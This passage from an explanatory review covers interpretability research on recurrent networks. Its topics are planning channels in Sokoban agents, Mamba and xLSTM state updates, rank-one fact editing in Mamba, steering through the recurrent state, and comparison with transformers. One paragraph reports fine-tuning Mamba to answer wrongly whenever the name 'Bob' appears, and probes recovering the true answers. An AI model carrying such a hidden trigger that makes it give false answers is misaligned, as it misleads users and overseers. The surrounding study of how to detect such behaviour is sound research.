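| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The next box is slightly easier to read from the network than the player's direction, but changing either has little effect. Only the box directions seem to drive the moves. Interventions on them have a success rate that rises to 82.5% if only one of the three alternative directions has to work. The interventions often failed when the new push would have left a box stuck against a wall.

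In most cases, the network also returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped intervening. It can do this because it still receives the board as input, whereas an agreement network that has lost the information that "boy" is singular does not receive the word again.

### Weights that extend a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did not use probes. They examined the network's 96 channels, each of which is a single unit repeated at every square, and labeled 59 of them as holding parts of routes. One of these is active at the squares from which a box will move right.

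To test these labels, they erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step, so that the network recomputed the channel from the current board. Erasing this information in all 59 route channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points. Erasing it in the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5 points, compared with 41.3 points for 37 randomly chosen route channels. Directly changing the box channels altered the next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than using the earlier probe. Changing the player's channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for a probe, which had also given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

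The weights are the same at every square, so a rule for extending routes can be read from them. Activity in the "box moves right" channel raises the same channel one square further right. Other weights build the route backwards from the target. Connections to channels for other directions are weaker, so a route continues straight unless it has to turn. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along a route until the route disappears. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so only the stronger route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the suppressing weights between two such channels to zero, two equally good routes stayed active together.

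They also multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level after training only on 10 × 10 boards. To see why this can help, suppose, with invented numbers, that each square passes on 0.8 of its activity. Then 11% is left after 10 squares and about 0.01% after 40. Multiplying by 1.4 raises the factor to 1.12, so the activity grows until the squashing functions limit it.

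Of the networks discussed here, this one most clearly separates what the state holds from what the weights hold. Its state holds the route for the current level, and its weights hold the rule for extending a route on every level. Researchers have changed each separately, with the expected results. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other training runs.

They also claim that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Much the same team was more cautious in 2024, when they found no sign that the network compares plans by their predicted value. The suppression between routes is now evidence of a kind of comparison, but a route's activity is a poor measure of its value. Every move reduces the reward, yet long routes are no less active than short ones. The network tends to settle on short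 routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Someone who thinks that pursuing a goal requires evaluating outcomes could reasonably say that the network is not a mesa-optimizer.

### More time to think

If the state holds unfinished computation, extra updates before the first move should help. Guez and colleagues gave trained networks up to ten extra steps with the same picture, and the networks solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A plain LSTM did not improve. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7% with six extra steps. Bush and colleagues found that the plan they decoded with probes matched the network's later moves better after 15 extra updates.

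The network also gains computing time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68 at similar moments elsewhere. The plan then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside circles. Making the network wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles, so most of them probably serve to gain computing time.

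### How newer recurrent networks update their state

An LSTM's gates depend on the previous hidden state, so training has to go through a text one step at a time. Several newer designs remove this dependence so that computers can process many steps in parallel. Mamba, a language model that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, belongs to the *state-space models*. In simplified form, one channel of a Mamba layer computes

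$$s_t = a_t \odot s_{t-1} + b_t\,u_t, \qquad y_t = r_t \cdot s_t$$

where $u_t$ is the number that enters the channel, $s_t$ is a short vector that the channel carries to the next token, and $y_t$ is its output. The factors $a_t$, $b_t$ and $r_t$ do roughly the work of the forget, input and output gates. But the layer computes them from its current input, without using $s_{t-1}$ or $y_{t-1}$. Starting from zero, the state after three tokens is

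$$s_3 = b_3 u_3 + a_3 \odot b_2 u_2 + a_3 \odot a_2 \odot b_1 u_1$$

so each token contributes a separate term, which later factors only shrink.

The xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM by a group that included Hochreiter, has two kinds of layer. One keeps the loop through the previous hidden state. The other stores a matrix:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The layer stores a value $v_t$ under a key $k_t$, and later retrieves it by multiplying $C_t$ by a vector similar to $k_t$ and rescaling the result. This is the filler-role product again, with the value as filler and the key as role. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ depend only on the layer's current input, and $i_t$ can exceed 1, so an important new item can outweigh everything stored before.

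In the agreement network, unit 1150 controls the gates of the number units in its own layer through $h_{t-1}$. The equations of a Mamba layer include no such connection, so a unit with that role would have to be in a lower layer, whose output reaches the gates above it.

The terminology also changes in papers on these models, where "hidden state" often means the vector that passes from layer to layer at a single token. It is clearer to call that vector the *layer activations* and keep *recurrent state* for what the network carries to the next token.

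### Editing a fact in Mamba's weights

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied how a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights recalls facts, and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. First they used activation patching. The model reads "Michael Jordan professionally played" and predicts "basketball". It then reads the same prompt with "Pelé", and the researchers restore the layer activations from the first run at one token and one layer. They measured the effect as

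$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of "basketball". A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores the answer.

Across 400 facts, patches had strong effects at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Pythia showed a similar pattern. The effect at the end of the prompt appeared quite suddenly after layer 46. Sharma and colleagues also blocked the information that the subject's tokens passed to later tokens. The probability of the right answer fell most clearly when they did this in the earliest layers or in layers 43 to 48. The later group therefore seems to bring information about the subject to the end of the prompt.

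The second experiment changed the weights. *Rank-one model editing*, a method from research on transformers, treats a weight matrix $W$ as a store that turns a key $k$, such as the vector for a subject, into a value. To make the key $k_*$ produce a new value $v_*$, the simplest edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_* \cdot k_*}$$

Then $W'k_* = v_*$, while any key at right angles to $k_*$ gives the same result as before. The actual method also takes into account which other keys are common. A typical edit changes the model's answer to "Which country is Emmanuel Macron the president of?" from France to England. A good edit must also work when the question is reworded, and it must not change the model's answer that Joe Biden is the president of the United States.

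Sharma and colleagues tested 2,000 edits on each of three matrices in every layer. Edits to any of the three could work well in a range of early and middle layers, but edits to the matrix that produces a layer's output worked best.

This bears on the argument of Ramsey and colleagues, who found no part of their network's weights that corresponded to a single added proposition. Such an edit changes one association and leaves most others alone, so a network's knowledge can be modular in its effects. But the edit may still change every entry of the matrix slightly, so it isn't evidence that the fact was stored in a separate place. Sharma and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the places where patching has the strongest effect are not always the best places to edit.

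### Steering through the recurrent state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three interpretability methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, another recent recurrent language model. One method steered the model using the difference between its average layer activations for answers that show a behaviour and for answers that don't. The effects were modest. The largest effect in Mamba changed the probability of a behaviour by 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. Neither model responded much on some behaviours, such as flattery.

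They then calculated the same kind of difference for the recurrent state, and adding it also steered both models. Using both methods together had slightly more effect than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the layer activations already alters the recurrent state.

For free text, they steered RWKV's recurrent state only once, just before its answer, whereas researchers who steer layer activations usually add the vector again at every token. They took the state after an instruction to write in French, subtracted the state after an instruction to write in English, and added half the difference. Asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote in French about a dog called Harry. The paper prints only examples and gives no success rate for such stories, so we can't tell how reliably a single change to the state works.

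Edits to weights, recurrent state and layer activations last for different lengths of time:

| What the researcher changes | Rest of the same text | Next text, after a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | changed | changed |
| Recurrent state, once | changed until the network overwrites it | unchanged |
| Layer activations at one token | changed only through what enters the recurrent state | unchanged |

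Paulo and colleagues also studied knowledge that a model does not express. They fine-tuned Mamba to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes trained on prompts with "Alice", where the model answered correctly, could pick out the right answers in prompts with "Bob", even on harder questions. The probes scored above 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. These probes read the layer activations, so they don't show whether the recurrent state also carries the right answer to the next token.

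### What a transformer keeps

A transformer stores a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every token it has read, in every layer. At token $t$, an attention head computes

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\,v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_m}}$$

(leaving out a constant scaling factor), where $q_t$ is a vector that determines which earlier tokens count most. This store grows with the text, and later tokens do not overwrite earlier entries, so a transformer stores a thousand times as much after 10,000 tokens as after 10. The agreement LSTM carries 2,600 numbers however much it has read.

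Much of what researchers found in LSTMs does not depend on this difference. The split between lasting knowledge and current information holds for any network with fixed weights, and the warning that a network may not use information researchers can read from it also applies to Sokoban networks and transformers. Transformers also represent belief states, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with no recurrent state. Sharma and colleagues suspect that Mamba and Pythia show a similar pattern of recall because both predict text in order, and a model cannot recognise whom a name refers to until the name ends. This is still a guess, because they compared only one model of each kind.

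Other findings seem to apply mainly to networks with a fixed-size state. An LSTM needs gates to keep "cars" from overwriting the information that "boy" is singular, whereas a transformer stores the two words separately. Line attractors and the magnitude code of the small GRUs also preserve information in a limited space through many updates, but a transformer can remember earlier tokens without either.

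The difference also affects which experiments are easy to run. Replacing the whole state of an LSTM, Mamba or xLSTM at one step replaces everything the network has retained from the text. In a transformer, information about "boy" may have spread to the stored keys and values of many later tokens, and erasing it means finding them all. But blocking the connection between two tokens is easy in a transformer, because each connection has its own attention weight. Sharma and colleagues could not do this cleanly in Mamba, where a nonlinear step mixes neighbouring tokens before they enter the recurrent state. They could only block a token's influence on all later tokens together.

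Barez and colleagues point out that most current interpretability methods were developed for transformers. One question they say this research has not addressed is how recurrent states store and update information. The studies of Mamba described here leave much of that question open. They changed its weights, layer activations and recurrent state, but did not follow one piece of information through its gates from word to word, the way Lakretz and colleagues followed the grammatical number of "boy".
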